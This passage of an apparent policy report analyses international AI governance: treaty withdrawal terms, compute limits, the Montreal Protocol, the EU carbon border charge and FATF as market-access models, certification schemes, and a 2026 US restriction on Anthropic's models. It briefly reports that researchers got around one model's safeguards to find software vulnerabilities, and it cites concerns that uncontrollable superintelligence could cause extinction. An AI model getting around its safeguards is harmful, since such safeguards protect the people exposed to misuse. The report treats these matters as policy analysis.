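| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years, after about 14 years | None, but one exit ended the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice |
| Finke's proposed AI treaty | 4 months | Extraordinary events | – |
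| Scher and colleagues' proposed AI treaty | 1 year | Extraordinary events, and the country must give up or disable its large AI clusters | – |

Most of 86 international agreements required longer notice of withdrawal than the four months Finke proposes, which falls at the 28th percentile. Finke chose four months to match the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, out of concern that outsiders could develop frontier AI. If no outsider could, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause at all.

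Scher and colleagues are more concerned about countries that withdraw. Under their proposal, inspectors would use the one-year notice period to make sure that a departing country could not build dangerous AI after it left. Few governments would accept those terms for an agreement that only required them to publish reports.

Under pledge and review, the length of notice required for withdrawal matters less, because a government can weaken its pledge without leaving. If the United States pledged to test every frontier model, it could later replace that pledge with a promise to share best practices and remain a member in good standing. A more useful rule would require four months' public notice before a government weakened a pledge. At the panel's rates, the length of tasks agents can handle would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in four months, compared with 3.3 to 8 in a year. Other members would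 have some time to object or adjust their own plans, and the government would not have to keep a promise for a year after deciding that the promise was dangerous.

### The case for a binding treaty from the start

Scholefield and colleagues think voluntary commitments and broad principles leave AI with less oversight than other high-risk industries. They propose a treaty with a compute threshold, above which national AI safety institutes would audit models during development. Governments would have to pause a model's development if an institute judged the risk unacceptable. The treaty is "conditional" because development could continue as long as the audits went well. Accredited private auditors would examine the developers' security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership essential.

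Scher and colleagues would go much further, because they believe that nobody knows how to control an AI much smarter than humans and that such a system could cause human extinction. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. Members would locate and monitor AI chips, restrict some research and allow inspections at short notice. They could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

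On this view, self-chosen pledges fail because restraint by some countries is not enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Anthropic has made a related argument, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, that slowing down would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. Pledge and review does not set common conditions or provide inspectors.

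Supporters of a gradual approach can reply that no government is close to signing such a treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Scholefield and colleagues accept that a treaty may require the public and policymakers to see the risk differently, and they want incident reporting to begin now, partly because people often respond only to actual harm. Transparency could help build the support a treaty needs.

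The staged plan that Scher and colleagues describe is partly consistent with this reply. In the first stage, the United States and China would make a joint declaration, begin tracking chips and publish limited information about risks. In the second, they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the systems' capabilities and the locations of data centres. Other countries could start disclosing information in a standard format and make voluntary commitments. Binding limits would come after the two countries had tested ways to verify them. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September resembles one part of the second stage.

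Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical path and do not recommend it. It also differs from the Paris Agreement because it starts with two countries and keeps the most sensitive reports confidential. Confidentiality would suit governments afraid of revealing secrets, but outsiders could not judge whether either country was keeping its commitments.

Finke raises a stronger objection to starting with transparency alone. Ozone depletion was slow enough for governments to act gradually, and they began with a 1985 convention that committed them to research but did not require them to cut emissions. For AI, Finke would impose limits immediately and use the next five years to work out when it would be safe to relax them. Scher and colleagues warn that delay could also make a treaty harder to verify, because chips may spread to more places and more suppliers.

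Even if a treaty is out of reach for now, the pledges governments make first would affect how quickly they could move to one. Annual statements of principle would help little. Declaring large data centres and giving advance notice of major training runs would create a record for future inspectors to check, and governments could start doing this before they agree on a limit.

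## How three existing regimes tie market access to participation

A government that sees little benefit in declaring its data centres may decline to do so. Three regimes in other fields put economic pressure on countries that do not take part. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, bans trade in the chemicals it controls with countries outside the treaty. The European Union charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel, unless the producer has already paid a carbon price at home. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, names countries with weak controls, and banks become warier of them. All three have changed what governments do. But payments as well as the trade ban contributed to the Montreal Protocol's success, and while the other two regimes have led to new laws and carbon markets,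 there is less evidence that these achieve much.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The treaty controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once the standard coolant in refrigerators, and other chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Under the current trade rules, given in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members may not trade controlled chemicals with non-members. The rules also provide for import bans on products that contain these chemicals. Members agreed to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and to stop subsidising such exports.

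Two further rules tie trade to what a country does as well as to what it signs. A non-member can keep its trade if the members determine that it has met the treaty's limits and submitted data to prove it. A member that refuses a later amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals in that amendment, so a country has to accept each new round of controls to keep its full trading rights.

Brack reports that some negotiators wanted the ban mainly to maximise participation. Others mainly wanted to stop chemical companies from moving to countries without controls, and considered any gain in membership a side effect.

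Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person each year could initially wait ten years before meeting the limits. From 1990, a Multilateral Fund financed by rich countries also covered their costs of switching. According to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors had pledged $5.1 billion by 2025, and the fund has approved more than 10,000 projects in 144 countries. It pays for things such as new factory equipment and training for technicians and customs officers.

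Membership of the Montreal Protocol grew from a few dozen countries to 170 by September 1999, and ratification became universal in 2009, according to the WTO. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, but members later tightened this to a complete phase-out by 1996. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade (Dugoua 2021).

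### How much the ban contributed

Scott Barrett gives the trade ban much of the credit. He argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that the ban worked because members had a reason to carry it out. If they had kept buying CFCs from outsiders, production would have moved abroad, and members would have lost business without protecting the ozone layer. Members never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett calls the fund the carrot and the trade ban the stick.

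The ban also made joining more attractive as membership grew. A country that exported refrigerators would lose little by staying out while most of its customers were also outside, but a great deal once they had joined. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so the first members knew they would control most of the market. Barrett and Dannenberg describe this threshold as a way of getting countries past the tipping point. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) used ratification dates to estimate how countries influenced one another. Barrett and Dannenberg cite it as evidence that, because of the trade restrictions, early ratifications led others to ratify.

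The trade ban does less to explain why China and India joined. According to DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, the only major CFC users among developing countries to have joined around the time of the London negotiations that created the fund were Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela. China and India could make the chemicals themselves and might have formed a separate trading bloc with other non-members. By one estimate at the time, the two would account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. China joined as soon as members had agreed on the fund's terms, and India and Brazil followed in 1992. DeSombre concludes that the fund brought them in and that the trade ban alone would not have.

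The order of events supports DeSombre, since the original 1987 version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* already contained the import ban and China and India still stayed out. But the timing does not fully separate the effect of the money from that of the bans. The import ban took effect only in 1990, the year in which members agreed on the fund, and the export ban followed in 1993. China and India may have joined because they were offered money just as trade restrictions on non-members were about to tighten. The ban probably had most influence on countries that had to buy the chemicals, while countries that could make them had to be paid. A similar division might appear in AI, where the threat of losing access would put much more pressure on countries that import chips and models than on the United States or China.

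In another explanation, both incentives matter less. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2011) attributes the United States' ready acceptance of the ozone treaty and its rejection of the Kyoto Protocol to the costs and benefits the country expected from each. Barrett accepts part of this account. Ozone depletion harmed every country, mainly through skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make and sell the substitutes.

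However, the substitutes were less convenient than they can seem. DuPont, the largest American producer, stopped looking for them in the early 1980s and resumed only in 1986, during the treaty negotiations. DeSombre found that many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the chemicals they replaced, so companies had little reason to develop them unless customers were obliged to switch. The United States then taxed CFCs heavily enough to make substitutes the cheaper choice. The treaty therefore helped create some of the favourable conditions to which critics attribute its success.

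The incentives also had unwanted effects. High taxes in rich countries and legal production elsewhere created a black market, and in some American ports CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value of goods smuggled. Developing countries could also increase production during the grace period and later receive money to reduce it. In 1996 China applied for funds to convert one factory that made halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, while it was building others. The fund's committee eventually disallowed this kind of funding.

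### A later test with hydrofluorocarbons

In 2016 the Kigali Amendment extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment allows a rough test of how much the trade ban matters, because its ban on trading HFCs with non-members does not begin until 2033. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. They did so with no trade restriction in force, although some may have wanted to avoid the future one.

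Early compliance also looks good. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members met their first targets and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023. But the first target for most developing countries was only a freeze, and their cuts do not start until 2029. Ten countries with very hot climates have even longer, because some substitutes work less well in high temperatures.

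Money may now be a weaker incentive. Experts advising the members estimated that the fund would need $1.2–1.7 billion for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new, compared with the $965 million they provided for the previous three years. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) also describes a gap between the emissions of the gas HFC-23 that countries report and the amount scientists infer from air measurements. The measurements show that somebody is under-reporting or miscounting, which a review based only on national reports could easily have missed.

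Ordinary trade policy may help too. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022) found in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* that countries which liberalised trade tended to ratify the Montreal amendments faster. The link may not be causal, because governments that favour open trade may also be quicker to ratify treaties in general.

### The EU carbon border charge

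Factories in the EU must hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Without a similar charge on imports, a steelmaker could avoid this cost by producing elsewhere. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism therefore charges imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers need one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods, and the certificate price follows the price of EU allowances.

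Suppose an importer buys 1,000 tonnes of steel, making each tonne emitted two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the EU carbon price is €80 per tonne of emissions. The full charge on the 2,000 tonnes emitted is €160,000. If the steelmaker has already paid €20 per tonne of emissions at home, the importer deducts €40,000 and owes €120,000. If the steelmaker had paid €80 per tonne, the importer would owe nothing.

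In this example, the steelmaker and its customer together pay €160,000 for carbon whatever the home government does. The EU collects all of it if the government has no carbon price of its own. With a price of €80, the government collects the €160,000 itself, but it also has to charge for steel that never goes to Europe. A country that exports most of its steel to the EU therefore has a much stronger reason to introduce a carbon price than one that sells it mainly at home.

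The charge starts small because the EU still gives its own factories many free allowances and reduces the charge for importers to match. If European steelmakers received free allowances for 1.4 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel, the importer in the example could deduct 97.5% of that amount from its emissions in 2026. Its bill would be about €51,000 before any deduction for a foreign carbon price. The free allowances shrink each year and end in 2034, when the full €160,000 would apply.

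Importers had to start reporting emissions in October 2023, and the charge has applied to goods imported since 1 January 2026. Nobody has paid yet, because certificates for 2026 go on sale in February 2027. The EU has exempted importers that bring in less than 50 tonnes of most of these goods a year, which is about nine in ten importers, but the charge still covers about 99% of the emissions. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding about 180 products made largely from steel and aluminium, such as machinery, to stop manufacturers from avoiding the charge by exporting finished goods instead of metal.

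Several exporting countries have introduced or widened carbon pricing since the EU proposed the charge in 2021:

- Türkiye passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for a national carbon market.
- China extended its carbon market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium in March 2025.
- India set up a carbon credit trading scheme in 2023 and later gave factories in several industries targets for emissions per unit of output.
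- Brazil passed a law creating a carbon market in December 2024.

The case that the EU's carbon border charge led other governments to act is strongest for Türkiye, which sells a large share of its exports to the EU and whose officials openly cited the charge as a reason. The case is weaker for China, which had planned to add heavy industry to its carbon market before the EU proposed the charge. The charge may still have affected the timing and the choice of industries, since the three that China added first are all on the EU's list. Nobody can observe what these governments would have done without the charge, and all of them also had climate pledges to meet.

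When China extended its carbon market to more industries, it initially gave them enough free allowances to cover their emissions, so most companies paid little or nothing. The EU deducts from its border charge only the carbon price that a producer has actually paid, so a higher price at home brings a larger deduction. But exporters can also lower their bills by sending their cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere, which leaves total emissions unchanged. Barrett foresaw the measurement problem in 2008, when he pointed out that identical products from the same country may have very different carbon footprints.

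India and China object that the charge is a unilateral trade barrier. They argue that it breaks the principle, written into the 1992 climate convention, that rich countries should bear more of the burden because they caused more of the problem. Together with Brazil and South Africa, they have tried to put such measures on the agenda of the UN climate conferences. Poorer exporters have a more practical complaint. Mozambique has contributed very little to climate change but depends on aluminium sales to Europe, and its producers need money and expertise to measure and cut their emissions. The EU offers technical help but has not set aside revenue from the charge for poorer exporters.

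The United States also asked for special treatment. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the EU noted American concerns about small businesses and promised to work on applying the charge more flexibly. A country with enough economic power can therefore bargain over the terms of access, while a small exporter usually has to accept them.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It has about 40 members, mostly large economies, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, either as members or through nine regional bodies. The standards are 40 recommendations to countries, which include making money laundering a crime, requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and making it possible to find out who really owns a company. FATF is not a treaty organisation, and its recommendations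 are not binding in international law.

Experts from other countries evaluate each jurisdiction by reading its laws, visiting for about two weeks, and interviewing officials and banks. They then draft a report that the other members discuss and publish. The report rates the jurisdiction separately on the 40 recommendations and on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities prosecute money launderers and confiscate their profits. A government with good laws can therefore still get poor ratings for their effects.

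A country with enough poor ratings enters a closer review and usually has a year to improve. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, the threshold was failing 20 of the 40 recommendations or receiving low ratings on six of the 11 outcomes. If the problems remain, FATF may put the country on its "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, with an agreed action plan and deadlines. The "black list", for the most serious cases, contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar at the end of 2025, and FATF called on all countries to take countermeasures against the first two.

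Banks often do less business with countries on FATF's grey list, even though FATF does not tell them to stop. Checking customers there costs more, and a mistake could lead to a large fine. A small country's bank usually needs an account at a big foreign bank to make payments in dollars or euros, so losing that account can cut its customers off from much of world trade. Investors may also ask for higher returns. EU law also requires banks to make extra checks when dealing with countries on the EU's own high-risk list, which largely follows FATF's.

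The best-known estimate of the cost comes from an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021). Using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, they found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joined the grey list. The estimate is uncertain because countries with weak financial controls often have political or economic problems that would deter investors even without a listing, but an effect half as large would still concern a finance minister.

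Governments respond to being listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries brought their laws on terrorist financing into line with FATF standards faster than other countries did. Pakistan, on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, passed a series of new laws and completed two action plans totalling 34 items before FATF removed it.

The effect on crime is much less certain. FATF's own review in 2022 found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still did poorly on outcomes. On company ownership, about half the countries had adequate rules and fewer than one in ten applied them effectively. In a field experiment for *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers who wanted to keep their identities secret and sent more than 7,000 emails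 to firms that set up companies. Many firms were willing to help without the required identity documents. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

The result for tax havens suggests that outside pressure can change behaviour as well as laws. The United States, by contrast, helped to write the standards, and FATF did not grey-list it after a 2016 evaluation gave it the lowest possible rating on company ownership. Peer review with consequences may still be lenient towards the countries whose banks impose them.

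### The three regimes compared

| | Montreal Protocol | EU carbon border charge | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the market | Members, which had most of world consumption from the start | The EU alone | Large financial centres and their banks |
| How others observe a breach | National data, customs checks and measurements of the air | Importers' declarations, with independent verification of factory emissions | Visits by foreign experts and published ratings |
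| Does exclusion hurt the excluder? | Little, since it protects members' own producers | Some, through dearer imports, but the EU collects revenue | Little for big banks, which earn little in most listed countries |
| What poorer countries receive | Later deadlines and payment of their extra costs | Some technical help | Training, and more time for the least developed countries since 2024 |
| Participation | Universal by 2009 | Not a membership scheme, but more countries now price carbon | More than 200 jurisdictions |
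| Ambition | Rose greatly, from a 50% cut to a phase-out | New carbon markets, though often with low prices | Much better laws, with weaker effects |

In all three cases, the countries that imposed the condition lost little by doing so. Members of the Montreal Protocol wanted to keep out foreign CFCs anyway, the EU earns money from its charge, and a New York bank gives up little business when it closes a small foreign bank's account. Withholding AI chips or services would cost the seller more.

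Violations were also easier to detect than they would be in frontier AI. Scientists can measure CFCs in the atmosphere, and a verifier can visit a steelworks and check its fuel records. FATF's task is closer to an AI reviewer's, because it has to judge whether institutions work and much of the evidence is confidential. FATF also has the clearest gap of the three between formal compliance and results. An AI agreement that copied its ratings would need to give at least as much weight to what happened to dangerous models as to the existence of testing laws.

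Barrett warns that if restrictions apply only to countries that stay out, a government can join and then do nothing, so the restrictions also have to apply to members that fail to comply. But such penalties give governments a reason to promise little, as the laboratory tests suggested. Members of the Montreal Protocol largely avoided this problem, partly because the fund paid for developing countries' compliance and substitutes became available quickly.

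### Limits under world trade law

WTO rules restrict such conditions. Members generally have to treat imports from all other members equally, tax them no more heavily than similar domestic goods, and avoid bans and quotas. Exceptions cover measures that protect health or conserve natural resources that could run out. A government relying on an exception must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail, or use the measure as disguised protection for its own industry.

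In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require nets with an escape hatch for sea turtles. The WTO's appeal judges ruled in 1998 that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim, but that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. It had demanded that other countries adopt essentially the same programme it used at home, and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then accepted other programmes that protected turtles equally well and offered to negotiate with the countries that had complained. The judges approved the revised ban in 2001.

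The Montreal ban fits these conditions fairly well, because it came from a treaty open to every country and exempts non-members that meet the same limits. No government has challenged it at the WTO. Barrett and Dannenberg think past rulings suggest the WTO would favour multilateral efforts over unilateral ones, though they call its position on linking trade to climate policy ambiguous.

The EU designed its charge to match what European producers pay, and the deduction for foreign carbon prices helps answer the complaint that producers pay twice. But critics say the deduction ignores other ways of cutting emissions, such as regulation, which cost producers money without putting a price on carbon. Russia challenged the charge at the WTO in May 2025. The United States has blocked the appointment of WTO appeal judges since before 2020, so the appeals court no longer functions, and the losing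 government could prevent a final ruling by appealing to it.

Separate rules for financial services allow governments to take measures to keep their financial systems sound. A private bank's decision to avoid a grey-listed country is not normally a government measure, so the country has little to challenge at the WTO.

AI would involve both sets of rules, since chips are goods and access to a model over the internet is a service. Governments might also rely on the WTO's exception for essential security interests, which gives them more freedom but invites others to use the same excuse. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an AI certification scheme that borrows from FATF and would restrict imports from uncertified countries. Such a scheme would be easier to defend if any country could apply and different national laws could meet the same standard.

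### Who writes the rules

A measure can be legal and still seem illegitimate to the countries it affects. Barrett asks who should decide what a country ought to do and how severely it should be punished, and warns that blunt trade restrictions in support of an unfair agreement could start a trade war. He recalls that when Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council in 2007, many governments without a seat there were angry. They wanted the matter to stay in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote.

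The EU's charge is the most open to this criticism, because European institutions wrote it and exporting countries had no vote. FATF consults its regional bodies, but about 40 members set the standards for more than 200 jurisdictions. Many of the other jurisdictions adopted rules they had little part in writing because a listing would have done their banks serious harm. This may help explain why some passed the required laws but put little effort into enforcing them.

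The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more influence. Equal numbers of rich and developing countries sit on the committee that runs the fund, and a vote there needs a majority of each group. Since the 1990 amendments, the same double majority has applied when members tighten limits on chemicals already under control, and the result binds even members that voted against it. Developing countries accepted stricter obligations under rules that prevented rich countries from imposing them alone. A similar rule in an AI agreement would give countries without frontier developers a veto over new conditions for market access, which the United States and China might well refuse.

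## Market access as an incentive in AI: proposals and current practice

Several researchers have proposed making trade in AI depend on safety rules, so that a country that ignored them would lose customers, chips or both. No group of governments has adopted such a scheme. The United States and China each offer other countries closer cooperation on AI, but the terms have little to do with frontier safety. The EU makes safety a condition for selling the largest models there, but the condition applies to companies and doesn't require their home countries to change their laws. In June 2026 the American government suddenly cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, which gave other countries a reason to doubt that any access they earned would last.

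### The 2023 certification proposal

In the most detailed proposal, Trager and colleagues would have states create an International AI Organization to certify countries, much as existing bodies audit aviation and shipping safety. It would cover only civilian AI, because they expect progress on military AI to be slower. The process has five steps:

1. States agree on minimum standards for frontier AI.
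2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and appoints a regulator. In one version, the regulator licenses the training of models above a compute threshold such as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips.
3. The organisation examines the country's laws, checks whether the regulator can enforce them, and decides whether to certify the country.
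4. Certified countries refuse to import products if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified country.
5. If members agree, they also refuse to sell uncertified countries specialised chips and other things needed to build AI.

The import rule reaches further than an ordinary ban because it also covers products from certified countries that contain AI from uncertified ones. Suppose that Japan and Germany are certified and a third country is not. A company in the third country trains a model that reads X-rays, and a German manufacturer builds it into a scanner. Japanese hospitals could not buy the scanner. The manufacturer would therefore have a reason to find another model, and the third country would lose business even if it had never sold directly to Japan.

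A small country could join cheaply because, if it could not afford a skilled regulator, the organisation would inspect its companies and the government would only have to impose the penalties. A country with frontier developers would leave inspections to its own regulator, giving foreign inspectors less chance to learn its companies' secrets, and could also expect a seat on the board. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, alongside seats for countries without frontier developers.

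The main reason to join would be trade, and this incentive would grow as more markets adopted the rule. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the organisation and that their trade policies would then draw in others.

### Holding the leading states to the standard

Certification would do little if members went on trading with a powerful country that had lost its certificate. Punishing such a country is expensive, and each government would prefer to leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues therefore propose certifying only countries that have put the trade restrictions into their own law. The restrictions would then apply automatically, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

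They acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch. It could also unravel if a country with a large market left, because others might relax their restrictions to keep trading with it, and each defection would make the next more attractive.

The United States could stay outside a market-access coalition more easily than any other country. A coalition without it would have to refuse products containing American AI and do without the country that holds three-quarters of the computing power in the UN panel's figures. The members would probably feel that loss sooner than the Americans did. A coalition that included the United States could put real pressure on other countries but would have little leverage over the United States itself.

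The certifiers would also depend on the regulators they were judging. Leaving inspections to the home country protects secrets, but an American regulator would then supply most of the evidence about American developers. A leading state might also propose a standard without explaining the technical reason for it. Members could run their own checks, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it assesses other countries' aviation safety and bars airlines based in countries that fail. But a similar check for AI would need information that the leading state had already decided not to share. The Financial Action Task Force's lenient treatment of the United States shows how peer review can favor the country whose banks make a bad rating damaging.

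### A market for verified services

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that AI is reducing the cost of producing work much faster than people can reduce the cost of checking it. Companies therefore gain by using AI agents whose work nobody has verified, while other people bear much of the risk. Governments face the same temptation, because each fears that careful checking would make it fall behind other countries.

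One proposal is for a coalition of democracies to open its markets only to AI services that meet verifiable safety standards. The coalition would enforce this rule with "digital border measures" against services without a certificate. Foreign providers could supply cryptographic receipts, records that show which version of a model did the work and that nobody has altered the log. A bank, for example, could check these receipts automatically without trusting the provider's government.

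The receipts would not give the coalition all the proof it needs. They could show that an approved model drafted a contract, but the approval would still depend on somebody's tests of that model. Catalini and colleagues themselves argue that human checking is scarce, and that using AI to check AI can create false confidence because both may share blind spots. They discuss the coalition in only a few paragraphs and leave open who would write its standards. The coalition would have the most leverage over companies that earn a lot in its markets, and much less over a government that mainly wants AI for its own army or police.

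### Chips for members only

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would control chip sales. Members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another, with at least 14 days' notice so that the treaty's technical body could track them. They would normally refuse sales to non-members. Other advanced chips could go to non-members only with authorisation. Members could also receive access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and the treaty's leaders could use economic sanctions if these benefits did not attract enough countries.

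The rules for chip-making machines are stricter. Even a member would need unanimous approval from the treaty's executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. AI chips usually last only a few years, but a factory can keep producing them. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up its own chip industry with other members' help, and then leave.

In this design, the United States and China, the two strongest AI powers, would decide who gets access to chips. Their involvement would make the threat to deny other countries access much more credible. But access to chips would give neither of them a reason to join. They would have to join because they feared superintelligence more than they feared each other.

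### What governments offer now

| Arrangement | Access on offer | Who can get it | Frontier safety commitment in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Investment, cooperation on supply chains, and plans for wider access to computing power | Governments that join the American-led group | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation on AI innovation | Member countries, 29 of which have signed the founding agreement | None in Tanner and colleagues' account |
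| EU AI Act | The right to sell general-purpose models in the EU | Companies from any country | Yes, from the company |

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. Its founding declaration is not binding. After a second summit in June 2026, Tanner and colleagues counted 24 signatories, including the EU. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, which endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

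Thirty-five governments also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* at that summit. In the Japanese Foreign Ministry's copy, they support "pro-innovation regulation", intend to expand access to computing power, and will explore exporting AI technology together. They also say that builders and others should be able to test and deploy "secure and trusted" AI, but the statement requires no safety tests and never mentions dangerous capabilities. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The wording is loose enough that a signatory could probably keep strict rules, and the EU joined Pax Silica without giving up the AI Act.

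Ten members went a little further in November. In the San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and to set up five working groups. One will cover the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the declaration's term for AI. That group could take up frontier safety, but the declaration does not require it to. The declaration also imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

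Smaller members mostly hope for investment. The Philippines expects to sign by the end of 2026 and has proposed a 4,000-acre centre for electronics manufacturing, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). Opponents fear the centre will damage the environment and displace farming and fishing communities. Panama will host an American-funded trial of a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* also mentions a "concierge" service for signatories.

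Countries have not needed to join Pax Silica to get American chips. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* describes a briefing at which Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of Pax Silica, defended the sale of some Nvidia AI chips to China. A promise of chips is worth less to members if China, the main rival outside the group, can buy some of them anyway.

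The terms of China's World AI Cooperation Organization are less clear. When Premier Li Qiang proposed it, he said China was willing to share its experience and products with other countries, particularly in the global South. At the conference where the first members signed up, Chinese planners released an AI cooperation plan covering eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. Tanner and colleagues, however, report no safety condition for joining the organisation. A country that wants help with data centres or training may find the offer attractive whatever its own rules on frontier AI.

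### The AI Act as a condition of sale

The AI Act is the only one of the three arrangements with both a frontier safety condition and a penalty. As adopted in 2024, the Act allows the European Commission to enforce the duties for general-purpose models from August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the developer to withdraw a model from the market.

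The EU assesses each company and model separately, whereas the certification proposal applies to countries. A careful Chinese developer could sell in Europe even if China had no frontier safety law, and strict American law would not guarantee an American developer access. This makes the EU's condition for access easier to apply, because the EU does not have to assess the American government, but it also gives that government no direct reason to change its law.

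The EU's AI Act could indirectly affect company practice and regulation outside Europe. Trager and colleagues point to the EU's data protection law, which influenced company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. A developer that has already tested a model for Europe can sell it elsewhere at little extra cost, and may want its home government to impose the same duties on its competitors. But a developer can also withhold a product from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with a model that handled images as well as text, blaming unpredictable regulation. The Act also has little influence over a model that an American company uses only inside its own laboratories, because the company is not selling it in Europe.

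### The American restrictions on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The order took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

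The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, made by a Chinese company. If so, the order denied foreigners little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, though government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

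The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, reprinting a New York Times report, the company also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider the decision if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. In November, Anthropic put a successor to Fable 5 on general release.

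The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first major American use of export law against AI models instead of chips. It also shows that market access can be an effective incentive when a government uses it on its own companies. Within 18 days, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and made several promises to get its foreign customers back. No foreign government had asked for any of this or had a say in the terms.

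### How reliable a reward access would be

Market access works as a reward for good behaviour only if countries that behave well can be fairly sure of keeping it. The June order gave them no such assurance. It applied to every foreign national whatever their government had done, so even countries with excellent testing laws lost access. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government's willingness to remove the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" had made its export strategy irrelevant.

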